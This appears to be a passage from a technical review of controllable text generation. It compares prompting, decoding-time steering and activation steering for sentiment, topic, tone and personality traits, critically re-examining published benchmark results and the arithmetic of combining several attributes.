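
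The scorer used to build a prompt set should therefore have different training data from the scorer used in testing, and preferably a different design. Two of the three sentiment classifiers that Lorandi and Belz used were trained on the same film reviews, so they would make a poor pair. The third was trained on Yelp reviews and agreed with the others least, but it missed 27% of positive reviews in a benchmark test. If it were used to build the negative set, much mildly positive text would be included. One of the film-review classifiers could be used to build the set, and a language model given a written definition could be used to test with it.

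People should also label a sample of the model's own continuations, including some from every group. With 400 labels, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 8 points for the 100 labels from Gehman and colleagues. If the two scorers rank steering methods differently, these labels can help decide which ranking to trust.

For length, the same scorer can both guide generation and evaluate the output, because every correct word counter gives the same count. For sentiment and topic, the release should include the prompts, the continuations, every score and the weights of both the guiding and the evaluating classifier. Later researchers could then rescore the whole set with a better classifier. They could also reuse the original classifiers, whereas Perspective's users cannot return to an earlier version.

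## Comparisons of methods under the same test conditions

Most of the scores so far come from a method's inventors, who chose the prompts, the classifier and the rival methods. Lorandi and Belz tried to remove these differences in test conditions by running 12 systems on the same prompts and scoring all the output the same way. Several systems built for controlled generation beat much larger models that were simply asked for the desired attribute, but in two other large comparisons, simply asking worked better.

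### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz searched an archive of language-technology papers in September 2023 and found 44 that controlled sentiment, topic or required keywords. Only ten came with usable code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics did not match the rest, then added two systems that other papers often use as baselines and two prompted models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. None of the resulting 12 systems is a self-guided detoxification method. The study did not test length control or have people rate the texts.

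Each system generated three texts, each with a different random seed, for every pairing of a prompt with a requested sentiment or topic. For sentiment alone, this makes about 43,000 texts per system. The overall scores weight the four prompt sets by size, so the neutral prompts of Liu and colleagues account for 69% of each score and the 35 PPLM prompts for only half a percent.

Some conditions still differed, because Lorandi and Belz kept each system's original settings. For example, GeDi steered GPT-2 XL and generated up to 100 tokens, while PPLM steered GPT-2 Medium and generated up to 50. The table shows control accuracy, averaged over three classifiers per attribute.

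| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, request only | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, request with examples | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| Falcon 40B, request only | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| Falcon 40B, request with examples | 65.8% | 39.0% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – |
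| CTRL | – | 40.6% |

(The other two systems are C BART, which controls only keywords, and Multi CTG, which ran only on the two-attribute task.)

In Lorandi and Belz's comparison, Llama 2 with a one-line request came within two points of the best system on sentiment and beat four of the seven specialised ones. Their conclusion that specialised systems consistently outperform general-purpose models is therefore too strong for sentiment. The specialised systems do need far fewer computing resources. Prior CTG, which puts trained vectors in front of the text, used 6.6 GB of memory, compared with 138 GB for Llama 2.

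The topic scores are harder to compare because PPLM and CAT-PAW lacked three of the four topics. Their scores apparently cover only science and technology, the topic on which every system did best. Prior CTG and GeDi handled all four topics well.

The prompted models might also have done better with different examples. Their prompts used the same neutral sentences for every attribute. The one meant to show negative sentiment just stated the size of a sail that a company planned to fly. Examples like this teach a model to write neutral text, which probably explains why adding them lowered both models' sentiment scores.

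### Disagreement among the measures

Prior CTG ranks first for sentiment and GeDi third when the three classifiers' scores are averaged. By majority vote, GeDi ranks first with 97.4% and Prior CTG third with 92.4%. The DistilBERT and T5 classifiers both score GeDi above Prior CTG, while the DeBERTa classifier scores it 11 points below. Prior CTG's first place therefore depends on the DeBERTa classifier, which comes from the group that built Prior CTG. On topic, that group's classifier gave Prior CTG no such advantage, but it scored PPLM at 82%, compared with 69% and 66% from the other two classifiers.

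Perplexity and SLOR, which adjusts for rare words, disagree even more. Their correlation across all the sentiment systems was −0.07, or practically none. Without the two prompted models it was −0.98, which is close to perfect agreement because low perplexity and high SLOR are both good.

Lorandi and Belz think perplexity penalises the prompted models for good but unusual sentences. Alternatively, a few strange outputs may dominate the average. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has a perplexity of 190,000, the mean is about 1,920, close to Falcon's score. SLOR uses logarithms, and on a logarithmic scale the same hundred texts average 22. In Liu and colleagues' test, occasional degenerate texts raised PPLM's average perplexity to 142.

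### Scores at chance level

DExperts scored 50.4% on sentiment, about what a system would score if it ignored the requested sentiment. Every prompt comes with one request for positive text and one for negative text. A system that writes positive text 70% of the time regardless of the request, for example, would satisfy 70% of the positive requests and 30% of the negative ones, which averages to 50%.

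The 50.4% score almost certainly comes from a failed run. The study's appendix lists the control strength $\alpha$ for DExperts as 0.0, which, unless it is a misprint, means that the steering was off and the score is for ordinary GPT-2 text. Liu and colleagues had used 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text, and succeeded about 95% of the time on the same neutral prompts.

Multi CTG also appears to have failed. In the two-attribute test, it got 50.1% of sentiments, 24.9% of topics and 12.5% of combinations right. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignores the request would get 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Even a weak method should do slightly better than that on at least one of the three. The listed settings include no obvious cause this time.

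*Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to rerun the tests of Prior CTG and Multi CTG. It found that reruns do not always give the original results and can expose errors in how the original papers reported them.

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with published scores on the same prompts.

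| System and task | Rerun | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 91.6% | 99.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 82.2% | 78.8% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 64.9% | 80.1% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 50.5% | 95.4% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 89.7% | 97.8% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 76.5% | 49.1% |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between the two columns is 0.31, which is not statistically significant, and Lorandi and Belz take this as a sign that published claims can badly misrepresent what a system can do. But most of the discrepancy comes from the DExperts run. Without it, four scores fell and three rose, and the correlation is 0.74, just short of significance for seven pairs. Differences of 8 to 15 points, like those for Prior CTG and BOLT, are still large enough to change a ranking.

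### Two attributes in one text

Papers on controlling several attributes often report the average of the separate success rates. This overstates success, because someone who asks for a cheerful text about sport wants both in the same text. In the two-attribute test, Prior CTG got the sentiment right 85.5% of the time and the topic right 64.9% of the time, an average of 75.2%. Its joint accuracy, the share of texts with both right, was 53.9%.

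If success on one attribute had nothing to do with success on the other, the joint accuracy would be the product of the two rates:

$$0.855\times 0.649=0.555$$

The actual figure is very close. For Prior CTG this is weak evidence of independence, since with two rates this high, at least 50.4% of texts must meet both targets. Falcon is a better test because its rates of 67.9% and 40.7% allow a joint accuracy anywhere from 8.6% to 40.7%. Its joint accuracy was 29.3%, close to the product of the two rates, 27.6%.

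Much of the gap between the average and the joint accuracy is therefore arithmetic. Interference could also occur, meaning that the system loses some control over one attribute because it is steering another at the same time. Detecting interference requires comparing each rate with the same system's rate when it controlled that attribute alone. The table shows this comparison, with all rates based on the majority vote of the same classifiers. "Expected" is the product of the two rates from the separate tests.

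| System | Sentiment alone | Sentiment with topic | Topic alone | Topic with sentiment | Expected joint | Actual joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 64.9% | 76.4% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2, request only | 89.1% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Falcon, request only | 77.0% | 67.9% | 46.8% | 40.7% | 36.1% | 29.3% |
| PPLM | 73.2% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 86.6% | 47.7% | 51.9% |

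Prior CTG and Llama 2 have similar joint accuracies for different reasons. Prior CTG controls topic well on its own, but its topic accuracy drops 18 points when it also has to control sentiment, and its joint accuracy is 22 points below the expected level. Llama 2 loses almost no accuracy when a second attribute is added. Its joint accuracy is low because its topic accuracy, as measured by these classifiers, is low even when topic is the only attribute requested. Llama 2 might improve with a better way of asking for a topic, while Prior CTG needs a better way of combining attributes.

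Some of Prior CTG's loss may come from a change in procedure. It took 3.5 seconds per text when combining attributes and about a third of a second otherwise, and its combined texts were far more repetitive. For PPLM the comparison breaks down altogether, because its topic accuracy rose by 21 points when sentiment was added. Lorandi and Belz had run the topic test with a step size of 0.03 and the combined test with 0.1, so PPLM was probably just steering harder towards the topic. (Their text names PPLM as the best system at combining attributes, but their table puts Prior CTG first, even though PPLM probably had only the easiest topic to handle.)

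### Comparisons that prompting won

Ashok and Póczos compared methods on models with about 7 billion parameters, using their human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. Each method continued 50 prompts per task, or 20 for topic, and three people rated every text. The sentiment and toxicity columns below show results for Mistral 7B, except for the prompted results, which come from its instruction-following version. All results in the topic column come from the instruction-following version.

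| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 |
| Air-Decoding | 6.57 | 7.02 | 6.97 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 |
| FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.63 | 7.14 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.42 | 7.57 | 7.21 |
| Request only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
| Written by a person | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |

A plain request to the model did as well as the human writer, who was the paper's first author, and better than every steering method. FUDGE and NeuroLogic still did worse than the plain request when run on the instruction-following version of the model. Air-Decoding reached about 97% sentiment accuracy on GPT-2 in its own paper, but here its text was rated less positive than text generated without control, and its fluency rating fell from 7.60 to 6.63. Its settings may not have suited the newer model.

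This comparison also included length. NeuroLogic scores each candidate token by generating a likely continuation and checking whether it meets the requirement, which gives a direct but rough estimate of the future factor. On the RealToxicityPrompts openings, it produced exactly three sentences 96% of the time, compared with 88% for a plain request. When the requirement was one to ten words, it succeeded only 8% of the time, compared with 78% for the plain request. Looking ahead evidently doesn't help much when the model's likely continuations are all too long.

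Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested activation steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models had to work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

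$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the whole score is zero, as when an answer mentions the bridge but doesn't address the question.

Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best activation method, a vector trained on examples of each concept. A simpler average-difference vector, much like the one for conciseness, averaged 0.239. On the smaller model, the trained vector came fairly close to prompting at one layer, with 0.633 against 0.698. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07 and the trained vector scored at most 0.630.

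Steering with sparse autoencoder features was one of the weaker methods in *AxBench*, averaging just 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split a model's activations into many separate features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used forum posts labelled with tags like "baseball" to find out which feature stood for which topic. Steering with these features then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that had scored about 0.6 on the larger model, but still did worse than prompting. As with DExperts, the result depended heavily on how well the method was set up.

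### Why the winners differ

GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions and responds poorly to plain requests, so Lorandi and Belz compared a steered GPT-2 with other models that were prompted. Tests that compare steering and prompting on the same model fit the idea that instruction training makes the difference. PREADD clearly beat a plain prompt at changing the sentiment of reviews on OPT, which has no such training, while RSA-Control added little to a chat model that already followed the prompt well. Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting instruction-tuned models can seem an unfair baseline, since they were trained to do what the prompt asks. This hardly matters to someone who only wants a positive review, but it means that a steering method's loss to prompting is not evidence that the method fails to carry over from detoxification to sentiment or topic.

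How researchers define and score a topic also affects the results. Lorandi and Belz asked Llama 2 for a text with a "World" topic and scored it with classifiers trained on AG News, where "World" means international news. A chat model could reasonably write about travel or the planet instead. Llama 2 and Falcon did worst on world news and business. When Ashok and Póczos asked for "World News" and had people judge the answers, a much smaller model matched the human writer.

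Control accuracy also measures only the attribute. On sentiment, Prior CTG and GeDi were slightly more accurate than Llama 2 with a plain request, but their texts were less fluent by both perplexity and SLOR. A harmonic mean of accuracy and fluency would probably have ranked Llama 2 first.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, show how the choice of metric affects the results for a single set of texts. They compared prompts and steering vectors on three instruction-following models in three areas, including sentiment. Some targets were broad, such as sounding enthusiastic, and others required a particular word, such as "hooray". A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on how well they met the target, how well they followed the instruction, and how fluent they were. The table gives the harmonic means of these scores for sentiment.

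| Method | Gemma 2 9B, broad | Gemma 2 9B, exact word | Qwen2.5 7B, broad | Qwen2.5 7B, exact word | Llama 3.1 8B, broad | Llama 3.1 8B, exact word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.61 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.01 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.35 | 2.71 | 3.27 | 3.03 | 3.54 | 3.04 |
| Average-difference vector | 2.92 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 0.01 | 2.62 | 0.00 |
| Trained vector | 3.21 | 1.64 | 2.76 | 1.11 | 2.78 | 0.78 |

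On Gemma, the trained vector produced broad sentiment more strongly than the prompt, scoring 3.27 against 2.97 on the target alone. The prompt scored higher only when the score also included instruction-following and fluency. The average-difference vector did far better here than in *AxBench*, which suggests that a vector handles a general tone better than a narrow concept, but it was nearly useless for producing exact words. Raising the logit of "hooray" would be an easy way to get that word, but neither this study nor *AxBench* tested a method that changes logits.

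For broad features of language, such as making a text more repetitive, the average-difference vector scored higher than the best prompt on Gemma (2.98 to 2.72) but lower on Llama 3.1. Neither of these two studies tests length directly, and this comparison comes closest.

Prompts may have an advantage because their influence varies from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a kind of activation steering in which every token gets its own adjustment, whereas the usual steering vector is applied with the same strength at every token. CAT-PAW had similarly improved older logit methods by varying the strength from token to token. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that steering for only a short stretch, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the control and does less harm to the model's general abilities. The paper still describes prompting as a strong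 baseline that often balances control and quality better.

The models in all these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Testing the strongest models of 2026 would be difficult because steering requires access to a model's activations or probabilities, which the developers of closed models control. In 2021, Liu and colleagues could steer a small version of GPT-3 because OpenAI's service returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Using the guides they had built for GPT-2, they cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text from 52% to 11%.

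## Experiments on steering several attributes at once

Steering a text toward two attributes at once usually weakens control over at least one. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole effect. The best results so far come from training the controls for each combination together, which gives up some of the convenience of decoding-time methods. Most of these experiments concern emotion, style or personality, and only a few include sentiment, topic or length.

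### Letting uncertainty set the strength

The additive rule combines attributes by multiplying their separate probabilities, usually at a fixed control strength. *ECO Decoding*, by Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), instead varies the strength from token to token. They tested this on chatbot replies that had to express a requested emotion, such as happiness, and perform a requested dialogue act, such as asking a question.

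The strength depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every candidate is equally likely. At each step the program takes the most probable tokens, computes the entropy $e$ and converts it into a weight:

$$\alpha=1+\frac{1}{1+e}$$

It does this once for the language model, and once for each attribute classifier, whose entropy measures how evenly its scores are spread over the candidates. With $c$ for an attribute and $\lambda$ for the overall control strength, the next token has the probability

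$$P\propto P_{\text{lm}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{\alpha_{\text{lm}}}\prod_{c}P(c\mid x_{\le t})^{\lambda\alpha_c}$$

A distribution with no uncertainty gets a weight of 2, and one with an entropy of 3 gets 1.25. The language model therefore counts for more where grammar nearly dictates the next word. In a small dialogue model, entropy averaged 3.0 for prepositions, 4.8 for nouns and 5.0 for adjectives. (The published equations apply a softmax to probabilities, where one would expect logits. Taken literally, with 50 candidates and a temperature of 1, every weight would be between 1.20 and 1.21, so the actual program probably works differently.)

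Shin and colleagues added ECO to FUDGE and to two other systems, Director and DASC, which build the attribute classifier into the language model. They tuned $\lambda$ until the replies were as grammatical as uncontrolled ones, then measured accuracy. ECO improved two-attribute control by 0.2 to 3 percentage points on everyday conversations, and by 3 to 6 points with Director on conversations about services such as hotels and trains. These gains are useful for a change that needs no training, but combining the attributes often lowered accuracy by more than ECO raised it. The table shows accuracy on the everyday conversations.

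| Method | Emotion alone | Emotion with act | Act alone | Act with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE with ECO | 81.0% | 66.4% | 46.4% | 45.6% |
| Director with ECO | 82.8% | 81.2% | 71.6% | 61.2% |
| DASC with ECO | 75.7% | 77.2% | 47.2% | 54.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, request only | 76.3% | 58.7% | 40.1% | 29.6% |

Shin and colleagues warn against taking DASC's apparent gain on dialogue acts as a benefit of the extra request. The grammar score to match was lower in the combined test than in the test of dialogue acts alone, which left room for stronger steering. The real losses on dialogue acts are therefore probably larger than the table shows.

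The prompted model lost 18 points on emotion and 11 on dialogue acts, leaving its dialogue-act accuracy not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four acts. Interference evidently also affects methods that don't change probabilities. The study doesn't report the share of replies with both attributes right, which for Director with ECO could be anywhere between 42% and 61%.

### Averaging several models, then rewriting

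Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, fine-tune a copy of Llama 2 for each attribute and look for the next-token distribution that is closest, on a weighted average, to those of all the copies. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $Q_i$ for the copies and $\lambda_i$ for the importance of each attribute, the solution is a weighted geometric mean:

$$P(x_t)\propto\prod_i Q_i(x_t)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda},\qquad \Lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i$$

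The exponents add up to 1, so the copies share a fixed amount of influence. Suppose the copy for love makes one word four times as likely as another, while the copy for courage makes both equally likely. With equal weights, the combined ratio falls from four to two. With four attributes, three of which make the words equally likely, it falls to about 1.4. The additive rule would keep the ratio at four. Averaging is less likely to produce nonsense, but it weakens the effect of each attribute as more are added.

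The program then has the draft rewritten. Classifiers $C_i$ score the attributes, and another copy of Llama 2 turns the errors into instructions, such as to increase the humour while keeping the theme of courage. With $T_i$ for the target scores and $x_{\text{prev}}$ for the previous version, the program tries to minimise

$$E(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,|C_i(x)-T_i|+\sum_j\beta_j\,|C_j(x)-C_j(x_{\text{prev}})|$$

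The left-hand sum measures how far the requested attributes are from their targets. The right-hand sum penalises changes to attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone. Each round has up to three rewrites. If no version is good enough, the program keeps the one with the lowest $E$.

C3TG reached an attribute accuracy of 90.4% on story openings from ROCStories, compared with 89.5% for a prompted model. On WritingPrompts the figures were 85.6% and 80.0%. Without rewriting, C3TG's accuracy on ROCStories fell to 65.2%, so the rewriting, a form of prompting with feedback, accounts for much of its success. Rewriting without the first phase reached only 59.4%. Human raters scored C3TG and the prompted model almost equally on ROCStories, at 4.74 and 4.73 out of 5 for matching the requested attributes.

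C3TG's advantage was clearest when the requested attributes conflicted. When Li and colleagues asked for joy at full strength and fear at 0.7, C3TG missed its targets by 0.08 on average, against 0.19 for the prompted model and 0.27 for language model arithmetic. With romance and love, which overlap, the errors were 0.07, 0.12 and 0.22 respectively. C3TG's rewriting minimises the same kind of error, so this test favours it if the same classifiers did the scoring. C3TG's four "topics" are knowledge, justice, humanity and courage, which are closer to themes than to subjects like sport or business.

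### Why separately learned vectors interfere

In activation steering, the equivalent of the additive rule is to add one vector per attribute. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between such vectors in Llama-3.2-3B. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a middle layer, it was −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone.

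If all the vectors have length 1, adding the concise and expert vectors moves the activation only 0.55 in each of those directions, because the two partly cancel. Adding the casual and empathetic vectors moves it 1.46 in each, because they partly reinforce each other. A steering strength that works for one attribute can therefore be too weak or too strong when combined with a second.

The vectors also differ in length. Among five personality traits, the longest vector in an early layer was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors had that length ratio and a cosine of −0.45, their sum would move the activation along the shorter vector by $1-0.45\times 2.8=-0.26$ times its length. This would push the text slightly away from the shorter vector's attribute, even though the user asked for that attribute. Scaling all vectors to the same length prevents this reversal, but the vectors still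 partly cancel.

### Gradients and rotations

K-steering, a non-linear method from 2025, steers with a small neural network instead of adding vectors. The network is trained to recognise all the attributes from a model's activations. For each new token, K-steering calculates which small change to the activation would most increase the network's scores for the requested attributes, and makes that change. The direction of the change can therefore vary with the context, but adding an attribute means retraining the network.

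ORBIT needs no training beyond collecting activations from contrasting texts. For each attribute it takes the average-difference vector and one more direction in which the contrasting pairs vary strongly. Together, the directions for all attributes span a subspace with at most two dimensions per attribute. The program splits each activation $h$ into the part inside this subspace, $h_{\text{in}}$, and the rest, $h_\perp$, which it leaves alone. It then checks each attribute $k$, whose direction is the unit vector $b_k$, and computes a gate:

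$$g_k=\max(0,\,-h^{\top}b_k)$$

The gate is zero if the activation is already on the wanted side, and grows the further it lies on the wrong side. The gates determine a combined target direction, and the program turns the inside part to face it:

$$r=\sum_k g_k b_k,\qquad h'=\lVert h_{\text{in}}\rVert\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}+h_\perp$$

If every gate is zero, the activation doesn't change. Suppose two attributes have perpendicular directions that make up the whole subspace, and an activation scores −3 on one and −4 on the other. The gates are then 3 and 4, and the rotation changes the scores to 3 and 4. The activation's length stays the same, so the program can repeat the rotation at every layer, whereas vectors added at every layer build up and damage the text. An optional extra push helps with attributes that the rotation alone barely affects.

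Ghasemi and colleagues tested five conversational tones and five personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy) on three models. A language model scored each requested attribute from 0 to 10. The table shows the average gain over unsteered text across the three models.

| Method | One tone | Two tones | Three tones | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
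| ORBIT | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.48 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 1.73 |
| Added vectors | 2.22 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| K-steering | 0.36 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

When three traits were steered at once, ORBIT, which uses a shared rotation, kept 83% of its single-trait gain, while adding vectors kept 22%. With three tones, both methods kept only 19%.

Some of the loss on tones may come from the scoring. Unsteered text averaged 3.9 in the single tests, 5.0 in the pairs and 5.2 in the triples. These averages should have been about the same, because every tone appears equally often in each set. The judge apparently gave higher scores when it rated several tones together, which left less room for steering to show a gain.

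An average gain can also hide a failure on one attribute. When Ghasemi and colleagues combined separate rotations to steer towards empathy and sycophancy, empathy rose in most versions but sycophancy stayed at about 2. ORBIT raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44. Since the separate rotations also preserve vector length, ORBIT's better results seem to come from its shared subspace. However, on the conflicting pair of concise and expert, ORBIT gained only 0.6 points for concise and 0.2 for expert.

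Suppressing the expert tone while adding a casual one was far easier, presumably because the two changes support each other. The casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4.

### Giving each vector its own axis

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, combine two changes. Instead of pushing an activation by a fixed amount, they move it to a chosen position. If $u$ is a steering vector of length 1 and $t$ is the target position along it, the new activation is

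$$x'=x+(t-u^{\top}x)\,u$$

Setting an activation's position along a vector works well for one attribute but creates a problem with two. For example, the vectors for power-seeking and for cooperating with other AIs have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so setting the position along the power-seeking vector to 1 also puts the activation at 0.87 along the cooperation vector. Moving that second position to −1 requires a shift of −1.87, which changes the position along the power-seeking vector from 1 to −0.63, so only the trait set last keeps its intended value.

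They solve this by describing the activation in different coordinates. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two vectors and $r$ is the part of the activation perpendicular to both, then

$$x=z_1u_1+z_2u_2+r$$

The program computes $z_1$ and $z_2$, sets each to the desired value and reconstructs the activation. Changing $z_1$ does not change $z_2$, so the order of the edits no longer matters. Rescaling makes +1 correspond to typical text with the trait and −1 to typical text without it.

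Ogasawara and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat choose between two answers, one of which showed a given trait, and measured how much its preference for that answer varied as they changed the strength of a second trait. For strongly correlated pairs, the average variation was 1.51 with added vectors and 0.83 with the new method. Setting positions in the original coordinates gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, an average of 0.67. The new coordinates therefore spread the interference equally between the traits but do not reduce the total.

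The new method also kept more of a trait's range. With the second trait held at its positive setting, the range was 3.5, compared with 1.8 for added vectors. Most of this improvement came from setting positions, which gave a range of 3.0 without the new coordinates.

Steering one attribute can change another even when their vectors are almost perpendicular. The vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness had a cosine of 0.03, yet wealth-seeking varied by 0.57 when the researchers changed the strength of the short-sightedness vector. Setting positions reduced this variation to 0.22, with or without the new coordinates.

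In the most practical test, the goal was to make a chatbot warmer and less sycophantic. Before steering, it chose the warm answer 61.5% of the time and the sycophantic one 85%. Adding both vectors reduced sycophancy to 51.5%, but warmth fell to 30%. With the new method, sycophancy also fell to 51.5%, but warmth fell only to 43%. This is a clear improvement, but the chatbot was still less warm than before steering.

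### Strengths that depend on the context

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, leave the directions alone and let the strengths vary. In each layer, a gate reads the current activation $h$ and computes the strength for attribute $a$:

$$\alpha^{(a)}=w^{(a)\top}h+b^{(a)},\qquad h'=h+\sum_a\alpha^{(a)}d^{(a)}$$

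The steering direction $d^{(a)}$ is fixed, and training adjusts only $w^{(a)}$ and $b^{(a)}$. The team first trained a gate for each attribute separately. They then trained the gates for each combination together, with all the steering switched on, using texts that had every requested attribute, so that each gate could learn to adjust for the effects of the others.

The experiments combined nine languages with 14 behaviours, such as formal or humorous text, on nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For example, a model might be asked to answer in German and to be humorous. The scores below, from 0 to 100, are harmonic means of how well the answer met each request and, where needed, how relevant it was.

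| Method | All nine languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Gates trained in sequence | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Request only | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Added vectors, constant strength | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |
| K-steering | 43.2 | 50.8 | 33.7 |

Activation steering beats prompting on instruction-following models when controlling several attributes at once, which it rarely does with one attribute. Training the gates together instead of separately added 18 points, and the jointly trained gates scored at least 80 on every model when controlling three attributes.

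The vectors in this test were already close to perpendicular, and Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is coordinating their strengths. After joint training, both gates tended to be strongly active at the same time, and they had opposite signs in 61% of cases, up from 29%. ORBIT is designed for directions that conflict, so it had less to correct here. On average it did slightly worse than adding the vectors, but it did better in English, the language of its original tests.

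K-steering came last or nearly last in both comparisons, but both come from developers of competing methods. On one of the three models in the ORBIT study, its single-tone score was exactly the same as without steering. The settings may have made the steering very weak, much as in the failed DExperts run in Lorandi and Belz's comparison.

Joint training makes it harder to add an attribute. The team had to train gates for each of the 126 attribute pairs, and anyone adding a new pair would need texts with both attributes.

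None of these tests measured sentiment, topic or a target length. The closest attribute is conciseness. In a separate test, ORBIT reduced the wordiness of answers, as rated by a language model, from 2.7 to 2.5 on a scale of 0 to 4, without making the answers less helpful or coherent.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, used CompMCTG, a 2024 benchmark that withholds some combinations of attributes during training and then tests systems on them. Its restaurant reviews vary in sentiment, cuisine, tense and the writer's gender, giving 40 combinations. One version withholds a single combination, and another withholds half. A system that ignored the requested attributes would get 42.5% of them right.

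The published results for GPT-2 Medium include two decoding-time methods, PPLM and FUDGE. PPLM scored 42.5% and FUDGE 41.7% with one attribute combination withheld, and both scored about 40.5% with half withheld, so neither had measurable control. The best trained method scored 68.7% and 65.8% in the same two tests. PPLM and FUDGE use a separate classifier for each attribute, so they shouldn't need to see the combinations in advance. Their low scores are likely due to the difficulty of controlling four attributes at once or to poor settings, but these results don't show which.

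Bing and Shao built a system that controls attributes through a concept code, which is a short list of numbers. An encoder learns to turn each training review into a code, classifiers learn to predict the attributes from the code, and a trained add-on uses the code to adjust the language model's layers. When generating a new review, the system has no text to encode. One obvious way to get a code is to adjust one until the classifiers recognise all the requested attributes.

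The generated text met the classifiers' criteria, but its accuracy was no better than chance. Across four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 46.9%, even for combinations in the training data. Many texts consisted of repeated tokens or had nothing to do with restaurants.

The optimised codes were three to seven times further from the training codes than codes that worked. The classifiers still classified these codes correctly, but the add-on had never learned to handle them. With these codes, the add-on changed the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model about 40 times as much as it did with a code from a real review. Penalising distance from the training data raised accuracy to 57% on GPT-2 and 53% on Llama.

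Bing and Shao got better results with a simpler remedy, a small network trained to predict the average code for each combination of attributes. It scored between 55% and 76% on the withheld combination, depending on the model. On GPT-2 Medium it scored 61.5%, below the best trained method, so it is mainly useful as a repair.

The same problem appeared when sentiment was the only attribute, so it is not a form of interference between attributes. In a test on product reviews with two attributes, the optimised codes gave the right sentiment about 73% of the time but the right topic only 20% of the time, close to the 17% expected by chance. The average codes gave the right topic 74% of the time. Any method that optimises for a classifier's score could fail in the same way.

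### Forty attributes at once

*LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026), a trained method, controlled between 1 and 40 numerical attributes at once, including word counts, sentence structure and vocabulary difficulty. A small network turns the target values into a vector and adds it to the embedding of the token that starts the text. During training the system hides a varying share of the targets, so it learns to work with any subset.

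To compare attributes with different units, Elgaar and Amiri measured each in standard deviations and averaged the squared errors. They took the targets from real texts. On this measure, two unrelated texts from the same source differ by 2.00 on average, and the uncontrolled OPT-350M model also scored 2.00. Most decoding-time methods did worse than this uncontrolled model. PPLM scored 5.99, and a method based on FUDGE scored 3.74. Mix&Match, which searches for text that satisfies an attribute scorer, scored 1.58, but its text had a perplexity of 165. A prompted Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 3.11.

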